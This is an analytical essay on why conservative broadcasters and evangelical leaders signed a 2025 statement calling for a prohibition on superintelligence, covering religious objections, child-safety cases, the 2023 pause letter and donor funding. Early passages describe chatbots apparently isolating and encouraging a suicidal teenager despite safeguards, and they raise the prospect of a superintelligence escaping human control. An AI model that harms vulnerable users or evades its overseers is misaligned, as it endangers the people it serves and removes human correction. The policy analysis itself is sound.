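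Conservatives had already made a narrower version of this argument about Meta. The Daily Wire's *Meta’s AI Bots Put Children At Risk. Congress Can Keep Them Safe* uses Meta's virtual reality business as part of its evidence against the chatbots, because Meta lowered the recommended minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10 after reports of simulated sexual assaults in its virtual world. The article argues from one children's product to another and calls for legislation on children's products, which is a much smaller step than arguing from chatbots to superintelligence.

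The prohibition would not have helped Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine, because it would have left their chatbots on sale. Their cases can therefore support it only as evidence about the companies. They are poor evidence about the technology, and Hawley and Garcia did not use them to argue about it. Hawley said the companies "know exactly what is going on", and Garcia said that Character.AI and Google had the means to add safeguards and chose not to. If they are right, engineers can make chatbots safe, but their employers would not pay for it. Beck's argument for the prohibition assumes almost the reverse, that even conscientious engineers could not control a superintelligence.

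An AI safety researcher might draw a different lesson from Raine's case than Hawley does. OpenAI presumably did not want ChatGPT to isolate a suicidal boy, so its safeguards must have failed. This suggests that companies do not fully control even their present systems, but it gives little idea of how a much more capable system would fail.

The record is also uneven as evidence of the companies' character. Meta's rules reflect very badly on Meta, which has a superintelligence division, but they aren't evidence against Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The parents' complaint about competition applies more widely. Matthew Raine said that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to beat its rivals to market. If competition made OpenAI hurry, it could make a more scrupulous company hurry too, and a superintelligence would be a far greater prize than a popular chatbot.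 But company leaders who believe superintelligence is dangerous have one reason for caution that they lacked with chatbots. A dangerous chatbot mostly harms other people's children, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten the executives as well.

Raine's more telling point concerned a talk that Altman gave on the day Adam died. Altman had argued for releasing AI systems and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low", and Raine asked, "low stakes for who?" Altman's policy is to learn from small failures before the systems become capable of large ones. OpenAI admitted weaknesses in its safeguards and introduced parental controls in September 2025, after Adam had died and his parents had sued. Defenders of the policy could say that this shows it working. But if this is how a company discovers its mistakes, it has no safe way to discover them in a superintelligence,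 where the first serious failure might be impossible to recover from.

People can have good reason to distrust the companies without supporting a ban. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who signed the statement, told CNN (2025) that the least governments could do was make companies test chatbots to ensure they did not encourage children to kill themselves. Parents who distrust a company can ask for inspections, lawsuits or criminal penalties, and they need a prohibition only if they think none of these would be enough. The statement also does not make lifting the ban depend on the companies' conduct, so Meta could build a superintelligence once scientists and the public were satisfied, regardless of the rules it wrote.

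### Did Bannon and Beck argue this way?

Children's safety was not prominent in the launch of the statement. The institute's press release lists the dangers of superintelligence, from lost jobs and civil liberties to extinction, but the list does not mention children. Of the signers the release quotes, only the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt mentioned them. He asked whether AI needed to "groom our kids" and said this was what technology companies meant by superintelligence. He was really objecting to the companies' consumer products.

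Beck had come close to the argument from past conduct several months earlier, after Zuckerberg suggested that AI could provide friends for lonely people. Blaze Media's *‘Get behind me, Satan!’* reports that Beck mocked this as a new offer from the people whose social network had already driven users to suicide. In the transcript on his website, Beck blames social media for isolating the young and says sarcastically that he is trying to work out "why our kids are killing themselves". He concluded that nobody should accept an AI as a friend, but he did not call for governments to prohibit superintelligence. When he urged his audience to sign the statement in October, he spoke about losing control. Tegmark brought up his own son and the babies harmed by thalidomide, but neither man mentioned the chatbot cases.

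Bannon distrusted the AI industry's leaders on other grounds. Two weeks after the statement came out, he said "I wouldn't trust these people to do anything", because they were incompetent at everything except a narrow area of technology, according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"* (2025). He did give child-safety campaigners a hearing. In January 2026, Perrotta reports, his guest Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell described the pro-family coalition to him and predicted that the whole country would sympathise with its argument. In March his programme covered a jury's finding that Meta and Google had designed their services in ways that harmed minors, according to the summary of Bannon's War Room's *Episode 5246* (2026). These broadcasts show that Bannon found the issue useful to his campaign against the companies, but they came months after he signed.

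The argument comes more from allies who are not among the signers the institute publicised. Hawley supplied most of the evidence for it, but he used it to demand rules for chatbots. DeSantis came closest to connecting children's safety with superintelligence. On 6 March 2026, at a discussion with the Tegmarks about his bill to protect children, he said that people should not try to build technology "that will supplant us as human beings", and that there had to be a way to "pull the plug".

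## Religious objections to superhuman machines

Better safety testing might not resolve DeSantis's objection to technology that would "supplant us as human beings". Some religious conservatives think certain machines would be wrong to build even if they harmed nobody. They make three claims, often in the same speech: that building a superintelligence is idolatry, the worship of something man-made in place of God; that merging people with machines violates a human nature made in God's image; and that a machine that ruled people would take away their moral responsibility.

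The hard case for all three is a superintelligence that met both of the statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition. That should satisfy someone who had objected only to the danger, but someone who thought the machine was an idol might still object.

Bannon and Beck both use religious arguments, but the people who make them at length, such as Joe Allen, Geoffrey Miller, Rachel Bovard and Hawley, are mostly allies whom the institute did not publicise as signers.

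### Joe Allen and *Dark Aeon*

Allen has worked out the religious critique in the most detail. He studied religion alongside cognitive science and human evolution for a master's degree at Boston University, according to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. He wrote about technology for conservative magazines before he joined Bannon's programme. War Room Books published his 500-page book, *Dark Aeon*, in August 2023, with a foreword by Bannon. *Dark Aeon* calls transhumanism "the great merger of humankind with the Machine".

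He explained the argument in an interview for CBN News' *Digital Abomination*. It begins with scientism, which he defines as the belief that scientific discovery will answer all the questions people bring to religion. He said transhumanism grows out of scientism and makes technology "the instrument of that salvation". On this account, transhumanism is a rival faith whose believers look to machines for what Christians expect from God.

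Some of Allen's evidence is weak. He emphasized Sophia, a talking robot that has appeared at the United Nations. Its maker, David Hanson, named it after a character in a Philip K. Dick novel who represents a divine figure in Gnosticism, an ancient religious movement that orthodox Christians rejected. The name may reveal something about Hanson, but his company is not among those competing to build superintelligence.

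Allen was never convinced that AI would bring collective ruin, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, so proof of safety would not remove his objection. In March 2026 he told several hundred people at First Baptist Church in Dallas that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with a "religion of AI". Gold's *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular* reports that Allen objected to people treating AI as a god that knows better than they do what is good and true. A superintelligence with a perfect safety record would make people more tempted to treat it that way, because they would have better grounds for believing that it knows better.

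Bannon was attacking transhumanism well before *Dark Aeon*. *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory*, a hostile Media Matters account that quotes him at length, reports that in February 2021 he called it "a religion of the technocratic elite" and predicted that it would fail as communism had. He told his audience to read *Homo Deus*, by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who later signed the same statement as Bannon.

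Bannon also encouraged Allen to take his message on the road. He told Gold that Allen was "perfect for that audience", citing his background in theology and his Southern mannerisms. So Bannon chose Allen partly for his persuasiveness, though Bannon may well believe the message too. He has called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit, the sin Jesus calls unforgivable in the Gospels. Allen told Salon that Bannon means this more literally than Allen himself would.

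### A god of their own making

When Beck interviewed Tegmark, he said that many people in Silicon Valley want to meet a God of their own creation. The Blaze's *Glenn Beck* (2026) describes a May 2026 interview in which Beck said that Altman wants to create a god because "strangely" he thinks he can control it. Beck thought trying to control it was hopeless and compared every possible safeguard to "a baby gate". Even when he talks about a false god, his complaint is mostly about control.

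Miller made the fullest argument that pursuing superintelligence is idolatry in his NatCon talk. He described most American AI developers as liberal atheists with a hole in their souls where God should be, which they fill with faith in a coming superintelligence. He said they speak of summoning a "sand-god", a name that refers to the sand used to make the silicon chips that make superintelligence possible. Miller said superintelligence would be omniscient, omnipotent and omnipresent, but could not offer love, mercy, holiness or salvation, and might demand that people worship nothing else.

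Superintelligence is far short of omniscience. A machine could outperform every human at every intellectual task and still lack a great deal of knowledge, and it would depend on electricity. Miller could reply that this makes no difference, because an idol is by definition a false god. In the Bible, people who bow to a golden calf sin even though the calf can do nothing for them.

Miller also wanted conservatives to treat the developers as "apostates to our faith", although an atheist who never held the faith cannot be an apostate. He wrote afterwards that he had tried to appeal to beliefs his listeners already held. His talk is therefore better evidence of which arguments he thought would persuade religious conservatives than of which ones persuade him.

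If the sin of idolatry lies in worship, it is a weak reason to forbid a safe superintelligence, because the sin depends on the people and not on the machine. Engineers could build a superintelligence to design medicines without worshipping it, and someone could worship a much weaker chatbot. A ban would remove one temptation, but people could still commit the same sin with almost any other object.

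Bannon's version is stricter, because he thinks making such a machine is itself wrong. In an interview with Jon Stokes for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, he said that the Holy Spirit in us makes us "in the image and likeness of God", and then, "And now this is man doing it." If people are usurping God's role as creator, neither safety tests nor majority support can justify it, so the ban should be permanent, which is more than the statement demands. But Bannon says he is not against AI as such, so he needs to explain why a machine cleverer than everyone usurps God's role and an ordinary chatbot does not. Intelligence alone is a poor answer for a Christian, who does not think that clever people bear more of God's image than others.

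Bannon also told Stokes that "we are summoning the demon", a phrase Musk, whom Bannon detests, used in 2014. Stokes, a Christian who builds AI writing tools, compared such talk to boys frightening one another with ghost stories around a campfire. Taken as a metaphor, the phrase expresses a worry about safety. Summoning a demon is foolish because the summoner cannot control it, so proof that people could control a superhuman machine would answer the worry.

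The main factual reply is that developers do not see themselves as making a god. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, Balwit (2026) writes that "building God" is a running joke at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area and that nobody she has met means it literally. She also doubts that her colleagues are filling a gap left by lost faith. As chief of staff to Amodei at Anthropic, she knows the people she describes but has a reason to present them as sensible.

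Zuckerberg was mocking others in the industry when he said that their talk of "this one true AI" makes it seem almost as if they think they are creating God, according to Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*. Bryan Johnson, an investor known for his efforts to avoid death, apparently meant it literally. Stonestreet and Sunshine quote him in *The Rise of Technopaganism* as saying that "we are creating God" in the form of superintelligence. But Johnson does not run an AI laboratory, and neither Beck nor Miller showed that this literal belief is common among the people building AI.

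A believer might answer that people can make an idol of something without calling it God, as preachers have long said of money. On this view, developers who trust a machine to abolish death and poverty have made it an idol by putting their hope in it. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it is so broad that it could also cover people who put all their hope in medicine or in a president.

Basing a ban on religious objections also raises a constitutional problem, which should trouble Beck in particular. The First Amendment protects Americans who worship idols and bars the government from establishing a religion. Congress could ban a machine for being dangerous, but banning one for being a false god would enforce a doctrine that many citizens reject. Religious signers therefore need a secular reason for the law, even if their own reason is religious, and the statement includes one.

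### Bovard and the merging of people with machines

Bovard, vice president of programs at the Conservative Partnership Institute, a Washington group that trains conservative staff, gave the best-known speech against transhumanism. She delivered it at NatCon on 2 September, and The Federalist published an adapted version as *How To Stop MAGA From Getting Corrupted By Its Own Success* (2025). She objected to using technology to take people's minds and bodies "beyond current human limitations". She traced transhumanism to the serpent in Genesis, who promised Eve that she would not die and would be like a god, and said it now resides in "the mephitic boardrooms of hell".

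She argues that God made human beings in his image, which gives every person a dignity that nobody may redesign. "Human dignity is not a problem to be solved," she said. In her view, mortality and weakness belong to fallen human nature, and Christians believe that Christ has already provided the remedy. She argues that transhumanists reject both the dignity and the remedy because they treat mortality and weakness as an engineering problem.

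Most of the abuses she predicted do not require superintelligence. She expected people to use the new technologies to eliminate children with Down syndrome and end the lives of old people whose care was expensive. Doctors can already screen embryos and, in some countries, help patients die. She did not mention superintelligence in the speech or ask for a prohibition, and she welcomed AI in health care and transport. She also wanted America to stay ahead of its foreign adversaries.

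The objection to merging with machines would therefore not rule out a safe superintelligence, which could design drugs in a data centre without anyone having a brain implant. People can also be connected to machines without superintelligence, since surgeons already implant devices that link the brain to a computer. The Washington Stand's *The Next Temptation* (2026), a religious argument against merging with AI, reports that China approved its first commercial brain implant in June 2026, for certain patients with paralysis. It also reports that paralysed Americans have controlled computers through implants from Musk's company Neuralink.

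Brain implants for paralysed patients are a difficult case for the objection to exceeding human limits. An implant that lets a paralysed woman write to her family seems to restore her to ordinary human life, as a wheelchair or a hearing aid does. Bovard could accept it, because she objects only to going beyond human limits. But the same implant lets the woman move a cursor by thought, which healthy people cannot do, so one device can count as both healing and enhancement. Beck seems less willing to separate the two. Discussing Neuralink in December 2025, he asked, "Are you now AI, or are you a person?", according to The Blaze.

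Allen goes furthest, since he counts billions of people with smartphones as the present stage of the merger. If he is right, nearly every *War Room* listener has already begun to merge, and the claim is a much weaker reason to stop at any particular point.

A religious conservative could oppose superintelligence because it would make merging with machines hard to refuse. If machines became far more capable than people, people might feel compelled to accept implants to keep up. Altman expected something like this in *The Merge*. Allen told CBN News that Musk foresees hundreds of millions or billions of people with implants, which would help them guide AI according to human will. But if the machine were already controllable, nobody would need an implant to control it, and a law against compulsory or enhancing implants would more directly address the remaining pressure to keep up.

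Some conservatives think Bovard and Hawley chose the wrong enemy. The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia* calls transhumanism a fringe notion and argues that the right has been looking for an ideological foe to replace communism. It says Hawley needs a frightening enemy to sell pro-union policies, and that men like Johnson are mostly harmless figures of fun. It also notes that Bovard called transhumanism both boring and an existential threat. Few Americans do call themselves transhumanists, but the belief can still matter if those few run the largest AI companies. Altman's essay is at least some evidence that one of those companies' leaders found the idea attractive.

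Bovard has a separate worry about chatbots, which does not depend on their becoming superintelligent. She told Stokes that materialists, who think that only matter exists, "never understand the portals that you could be opening", by which she meant literal ways for evil to reach people.

### Who answers for a decision?

Senator Josh Hawley ended his NatCon speech with a religious argument for self-government. *ICYMI* (2025), from his office, quotes him as saying that people are "creatures—not gods" and that their limits make them good and keep them free. Because there is only one God, he concluded, "we allow no man or class of men to rule over us."

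He was talking about powerful men, but the reasoning extends easily to machines. God holds each person responsible for his choices. People cannot be responsible for choices they do not make, so a machine that made their decisions would take away part of what makes them moral beings. Beck's fear that people will let AI decide for them and become its slaves is similar, as is Allen's objection to a machine that tells people what is good.

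Patients follow doctors, soldiers follow officers, and Christians have lived under kings for most of their history. A believer can accept such authority and still object to deferring to a machine, on the grounds that people must answer to God for what they order and a machine cannot. A judge who passes a cruel sentence has done wrong, but if he merely signs whatever a superintelligence recommends, he can blame the machine, which has no conscience.

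Proof that a superintelligence was safe would not settle this objection. People would formally remain in charge of a controllable superintelligence, since they could overrule it or switch it off. But the more often its advice was better than theirs, the less reason they would have to overrule it, and after some years a judge, for example, might no longer know how to reach a sentence by himself.

Even so, this is an argument more against certain uses of a superintelligence than against building one. A country could let it search for cancer drugs but forbid it to sentence prisoners, command soldiers or write laws. Southern Baptist and other evangelical leaders took a similar position in 2019. According to Religion News Service's *Evangelicals raise spiritual questions about artificial intelligence*, they affirmed the use of AI "to inform and aid" moral decision-making, which leaves the decision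 to a person.

Hawley's premise conflicts more sharply with the condition about public support. If a large majority voted to let a wise and harmless machine govern them, the statement would allow developers to build it. But if God made people to rule themselves, they may have no right to give that duty away, just as many people think nobody may sell himself into slavery. Of the three religious claims, this one is the most relevant to secular readers, because someone who does not believe in God can also think that people should govern themselves.

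### Moore, Kim and the calling to invent

The two evangelical leaders who signed were much friendlier to AI than Allen or Miller. In May 2025 Moore led a group of Christian leaders in writing to Trump (Future of Life Institute, *Christianity in the Age of AI*, 2025). They described themselves as "pro-science", recalled that Christians had founded the first hospitals and universities in many countries, and asked for an advisory council that would include people of faith. They did not want to slow the AI revolution, and wrote that "we must win" the AI race, though not at any cost.

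Moore's comment on the October statement repeats, almost word for word, the letter's sentence opposing autonomous smarter-than-human machines "that nobody knows how to control". But the letter said only that such machines raised theological and ethical questions, whereas in October he called them immoral. Either his public position hardened over the summer, or he felt freer to state his view when he was not addressing the president.

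Moore did not explain what made the machines immoral, apart from the danger, but the letter may hold a clue. Its signers wrote that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world in which nobody needs to work, and a safe superintelligence could bring that about sooner than a dangerous one. Their claim about religion is too sweeping, though. In Genesis, Adam tends the garden before he sins, which supports the idea that people are meant to work, but hard toil comes afterwards as a punishment.

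Many believers also regard invention as part of what God asks of people. They read the command in Genesis to fill the earth and subdue it as an instruction to cultivate and build. They consider making things ordinarily good, so they need a particular reason to call a machine forbidden. Bovard accepted this when she told conservatives not to "cower in a Luddite crouch".

Kim signed a multifaith declaration on AI ethics at the Vatican in the same month as the superintelligence statement, and he wants believers to help design the rules. *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (Kim, 2026) describes regulation as "a guardrail, not a brake". Kim grounds human dignity in the image of God, as Bovard does, but draws a different lesson. In the ancient Near East, he writes, the image of God belonged to kings and justified their power, and Genesis extended it to everyone, "slave and sovereign" alike.

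Geoffrey Hinton, who also signed, told AP in *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* that thinking machines may lead people to find they are "less special than we thought" and give up the belief that God made them in his image. Kim's reading of Genesis offers an answer to Hinton. If a slave and a king have the same dignity, it doesn't depend on power or intelligence, so a machine that outperformed them both would not reduce it. But this answer also weakens the religious case for a ban, because if superintelligence would not diminish human dignity merely by existing, there must be some other reason to object to it. Kim's own reason, in his October comment, was that people should not rush to build machines they "cannot control".

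## Why they signed in 2025 and not in 2023

Kim's worry about control was not new. The 2023 pause letter had already said that laboratories were racing to build systems that "not even their creators" could reliably control. But Kim, Moore, Bannon and Beck are not known to have signed it.

### Conservatives on the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute counts 31,810 signatures on the 2023 letter. Career Settler's blog post *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) reproduces about 1,340 of the earliest, roughly 4 per cent. Bannon, Beck, Moore, Kim, Beall and Joe Allen are not on this partial list.

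A name's absence from the copy proves little by itself, because the copy also leaves out people who did sign. Geoffrey Miller, who later attacked the AI industry at NatCon, is missing from it, but he wrote on 29 March 2023, in a comment under the forum post *FLI open letter* (2023), that he had signed and strongly supported the letter. The Future of Life Institute's own publicity is better evidence. In September 2023 its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) quoted eight prominent signers, including Steve Wozniak, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Danielle Allen, a political scientist who had sought the Democratic nomination for governor of Massachusetts. None was a right-wing broadcaster or an evangelical leader. If Bannon had signed, the institute or a journalist would probably have mentioned it.

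A few conservatives did sign. Emily Jashinsky, culture editor of The Federalist and host of its radio programme, is number 1,082 in the blog's copy, and a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning think tank at Stanford, is number 804. Neither signature is certain to be genuine, because pranksters had added false names and the Future of Life Institute vouched only for those at the top of the list. Jashinsky was at least interested in the subject, since she interviewed Allen about his book that August for the Federalist Radio Hour episode *Joe Allen On The 'Dark Aeon' Of Transhumanism* (2023).

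The signatories of the 2023 pause letter included a conservative journalist, a think-tank researcher and a psychology professor. In 2025 the institute added broadcasters with large audiences and the heads of evangelical organisations.

Conservatives were not the only newcomers. Prince Harry, the former Democratic national security adviser Susan Rice, Richard Branson and the actor Stephen Fry all signed in 2025, and none of them appears among the early signers from 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the 2025 signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. A good explanation of the change should therefore account for these signers as well as Bannon, unless the conservatives had separate reasons.

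### What Bannon, Allen and Beck said before 2025

Bannon was warning about the danger before 2023, so failure to notice it may explain why others on the right did not sign then, but not why he didn't. His broadcasts against transhumanism began in February 2021, two years before the pause letter. That month he said that "global elitist secularists" wanted to "go beyond humanity", and he promised to show viewers how this was connected with research on coronaviruses in Wuhan, as Media Matters reported. His guest Andrew Torba, who ran the social network Gab, warned that whoever controlled the chips in people's brains would turn them into "digital serfs". Bannon made a similar complaint about techno-feudalism four years later.

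But those broadcasts were mostly about gene editing, implants and vaccines, and someone can fear an implant without having thought about superintelligence. Allen brought AI into the argument. *Resist the Technocracy!*, an article in Salvo, a Christian magazine that also published Allen, describes two broadcasts in which he and Bannon attacked Musk. Allen called Musk a "Trojan Tesla" with an army of robots inside. The article lists a godlike AI, and a brain chip to protect people from it, among the things Musk envisions. It is undated, so it does not show that the broadcasts came before the pause letter. But Allen must already have been writing *Dark Aeon* when the letter appeared, because the book came out, with a foreword by Bannon, only five months later.

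Beck was also alarmed by then. In July 2023 he and Justin Haskins published *Dark Future*, which warned about AI and other new technologies. Beck, Bannon and Allen are not known to have commented on the pause letter. Beck's news site, The Blaze, summarized it neutrally in *Elon Musk, tech experts urge AI labs to pump the brakes*.

Beall was also worried already in 2023, when he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction two months after the pause letter came out. Less is known about what Moore and Kim thought of superintelligence before 2025, so they may have changed their minds. The other signers were already worried, so the question is why they signed the 2025 call but not the pause letter.

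### A different request

The two texts asked for different things. Besides the pause, the 2023 signers wanted new regulatory authorities for AI, government tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic content, and public money for safety research and for institutions to handle the political disruption from AI. By September 2023 the institute was also recommending licences for powerful systems, and Aguirre cited bipartisan support for a federal agency.

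The 2023 pause letter called for new regulatory agencies and a watermarking system, which Biden's officials would have overseen. Its first question was whether to let machines flood "our information channels with propaganda and untruth". Bannon's listeners had heard similar language from the people who banned his show, *War Room*. The 2025 statement doesn't mention agencies, watermarks or propaganda.

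The new request was also easier to support for anyone who likes AI. The pause would have stopped companies from training the next generation of ordinary models, whereas the prohibition applies to superintelligence, which nobody had built. This explanation fits Moore best, because someone who wanted powerful AI tools developed rapidly could hardly have asked laboratories to stop at GPT-4. Beall, who had asked Congress to accelerate AI development, and Beck, who sells a product called Glenn AI, could also sign the prohibition more comfortably than the pause.

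This explanation does not fit Bannon well. Since signing, he has called for the government to vet models and has backed a ban on new data centres, which would restrict ordinary AI far more than the pause would have. Long lists of policies did not deter him or Beck either, at least by 2026. That year, both endorsed a shared declaration of AI priorities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

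The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 was a single sentence about the risk of extinction and did not call for regulators or a pause. If the details of the pause letter had been the main obstacle, Bannon and Beck could have signed this statement instead, but neither is known to have done so. This is only a rough test, because Altman and Amodei signed the statement and Bannon would hardly have wanted to join them. Still, it suggests that different wording was not enough to bring the populists in, and that it mattered who else signed.

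### Musk's name

Musk was the most famous signer of the pause letter. He was quietly founding his own AI company at the time, as CBS News pointed out, so he was asking other laboratories to pause while he prepared to compete with them. According to Dastin, he and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn had also been early supporters of the institute.

News reports made Musk look even more closely connected to the letter. KSL's *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* cited the European Union's transparency register, which listed the Musk Foundation as a primary funder of the institute alongside two charities, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The Blaze also reported the Musk funding. The register was outdated, because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given the institute tokens worth about $665 million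 in 2021. But a conservative reading the news in March 2023 would have taken the letter for Musk's project.

The New American, a far-right magazine that belongs to the anti-communist John Birch Society, covered the 2023 call for a pause on AI development in *Musk and Other Tech Leaders Call for AI Development “Moratorium”*. The magazine asked whether anyone could "truly trust the masters of Silicon Valley" to keep people safe.

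Critics on the other side of politics made a related complaint. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that many experts had linked the letter's supporters to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do. It described longtermism as drawing on science-fiction ideas such as transhumanism. The early signers included transhumanists, including an officer of Humanity+, the movement's main international organisation, and George Dvorsky, who chaired the board of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which transhumanists had founded. Allen, whose job was to expose transhumanists, would have had trouble signing beside them.

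But distaste for the other signers cannot fully explain why they signed in 2025 and not in 2023. Harari, whose book on the transhumanist outlook Bannon had recommended, signed both letters, but Bannon still signed in 2025. Beck has no feud with Musk and quotes his warnings about AI with approval.

Tegmark told CBS News that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers, though he did not expect them to sign, so the institute did not leave Musk off the 2025 statement to please Bannon. If Musk had signed, Bannon might have had to choose between the prohibition and his dislike of Musk. Musk's refusal may therefore partly explain the alliance of 2025.

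### The institute's search for conservative allies

Well-known people seldom sign an open letter unless somebody asks them, and the institute asked conservatives much more actively in 2025 than in 2023. It had little time to build a coalition around the launch of the 2023 pause letter. Someone shared the text on social media before the embargo ended, when the organisers were not yet ready to publish it widely. They are not known to have approached Bannon or Beck that spring.

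Afterwards the institute recruited one group after another. In October 2023 it published a letter with Encode Justice, an organisation of young activists, and in February 2024 another with The Elders, a group of former presidents and other statesmen. The institute's government affairs chief, Jason Van Beek, had been an aide to the Republican senator John Thune. In May 2025 the institute put Moore's letter to Trump on its website. On 3 June Epoch TV, the video service of the conservative Epoch Times, released a long interview in which Tegmark said that researchers were much closer to knowing how to build such systems than how to control them, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark* (2025). The institute had been seeking conservative support for at least several weeks when the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in July, but the vote gave it a good reason to want Bannon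 in particular.

Miller thought AI safety advocates had started reaching out to conservatives far too late. After speaking at NatCon in September, he complained that most of them leaned left and were neglecting potential allies on the right, even though Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress. He also mentioned that Allen had interviewed him for *War Room* and had recently interviewed Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who would later sign the statement. Bannon's programme was therefore already in contact with people in the field before the institute announced that he had signed.

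Tegmark continued this effort to reach Trump's movement in interviews with Bannon and Beck on launch day. He told CBS News that arguments about AI had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" until then.

This outreach also explains much of the change outside the right, since an organisation that was recruiting actors, admirals and former presidents would naturally approach broadcasters too. It explains the timing well, but Tegmark also invited AI executives who did not sign, so Bannon and Beck had reasons beyond the invitation.

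### Did wealthy donors manufacture the alliance?

David Sacks blames the public's hostility to AI on what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex." He says rich believers in AI catastrophe paid for a movement and then presented it as a popular revolt. If he is right, the conservatives signed as a result of the donors' spending.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on organisations and grants that urged elite institutions to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. The donors have recently turned to the general public. Since 2025 the institute has funded 30 projects that make media about AI safety, under a programme that plans to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, an eight-week fellowship required online creators to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. ControlAI, a British nonprofit,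 paid for an episode of the YouTube channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views.

None of this money is known to have gone to Bannon or Beck. The known payments went to nonprofits, researchers and online creators, most of whom have no connection with the populist right. The dates also weaken the simplest form of the charge. Bannon was denouncing transhumanists in 2021 and Miller signed the pause letter in 2023, before the institute launched its media programme in 2025.

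Donors did help to manufacture the alliance, in a narrower sense than the charge suggests. Bannon already held his general view, but the institute supplied the specific demand for a prohibition on superintelligence, with its two conditions. It also supplied the website, the accompanying poll, the press release and the guest who explained the statement to Bannon's listeners. Without a well-funded organisation, Bannon would probably have kept attacking the companies, but he would not have signed the same statement as Susan Rice. Almost every political alliance needs somebody to organise it, and this does not mean that its members' opinions are fake.

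Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders agree less about AI than the institute's spokesman, Ben Cumming, suggested when he said it was the only issue on which they were "fighting for the same thing". The Philadelphia Inquirer observed that the newer allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears, and the donors were not paying to spread Bannon's main fear, that four men have too much power. If the donors had invented the populist case, they would presumably have made it more like their own.

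Sacks's complaint also applies to his own side. He has started an AI super PAC, and other super PACs backed by Meta and OpenAI campaign against strict rules. Merve Hickok runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability. She says the money on both sides has polarised the subject and drawn attention away from AI's effects on civil rights.

### A Republican government close to the companies

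In March 2023 Biden was president, and a conservative who asked the government to control AI was asking Democrats to do it. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. By October 2025 the officials who would enforce a prohibition worked for Trump. This made it easier for conservatives to ask for government action.

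The change of government also brought the technology companies into Bannon's political camp. Dastin noted that many people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts in the administration when Bannon signed. Opposing superintelligence would have suited Bannon if he wanted to divide Trump's voters from Trump's allies in the technology industry.

In an episode of *War Room* that Salon quoted in June 2025, Steve Bannon said "the most irresponsible people" were building AI for money, power and their own eternal life, and concluded, "It must be stopped." Salon suggested that AI might be just another part of his struggle with Musk for influence, and noted that he had urged Trump to nationalise Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

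The feud with Musk may well have made Bannon more vocal, but he was already complaining about the technocrats' wish for eternal life in 2021. A ban on superintelligence would also be a poor way to attack Musk, because it would stop his rival Altman just as much. The plan to override state AI laws did more to turn Bannon's general dislike into a campaign, because it gave him a vote to win and senators for his listeners to call.

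For Moore, the technology companies' influence was a reason not to sign. He had advised Trump, and in May he had addressed the president in friendly terms. Transformer pointed out that the statement was sharply at odds with the White House's views, so by signing it Moore risked annoying people he wanted to persuade. Bannon was happy to annoy them. Kim and Beck also had no obvious stake in the quarrel between Bannon and Musk. The rise of the tech right therefore explains Bannon's enthusiasm much better than it explains the other signatures.

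### Faster machines and plainer ambitions

AI improved a great deal between the two letters. GPT-4 was the most powerful model on the market in March 2023, but by the summer of 2025 several companies had systems that were much better at mathematics and programming. Their leaders also spoke more openly about building superintelligence. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim for it, and Meta named a division after it that June. The preamble to the 2025 statement refers to these stated goals.

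Beck's reaction to Grok 4 is the clearest evidence that such news affected a signer. Musk's company xAI released the model on 9 July 2025, three months before Beck signed, and he told his audience that this "was not your typical tech launch". The Blaze's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025) summarises the broadcast, in which he said that AI would progress from narrow systems to general intelligence and then to superintelligence, and that the last step "could be overnight". He called Grok 4 "an alien life form" and said that this was the last year "before things get really weird".

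Beck wrongly said that Grok 4 scored "100% on any test for any field". The same article gives its score on ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, as 16.2 per cent. His belief could still have influenced his decision to sign, even though it was inaccurate.

Bannon also believed what the developers said about AI. In the episode Salon quoted, he told listeners that Amodei, Musk and Altman were describing the present as a "Big Bang" for AI, and he called it the most radical transformation in all human history. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Salon that much of this talk is marketing, which helps companies raise money and seem important. If so, the marketing backfired by persuading Bannon that somebody had to stop the companies.

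AI progress helps explain why people of every political kind signed, and why the request changed. In early 2023, superintelligence would have seemed to many people like science fiction, too remote to ban. Two years later, they could read about the division Meta had set up to build it. But progress alone does not explain why Bannon and Beck did not sign in 2023. GPT-4 had just astonished the public, Allen was finishing a book about the danger, and Bannon and Beck were already worried enough to write or endorse books on the subject.

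### What their audiences wanted

Bannon and Beck may have signed because opposing AI had become good for business. They depend on listeners, and many Republican voters distrust AI. If the two men were following their audiences, broadcasters would probably have joined before other conservatives and talked mainly about what worried their listeners most.

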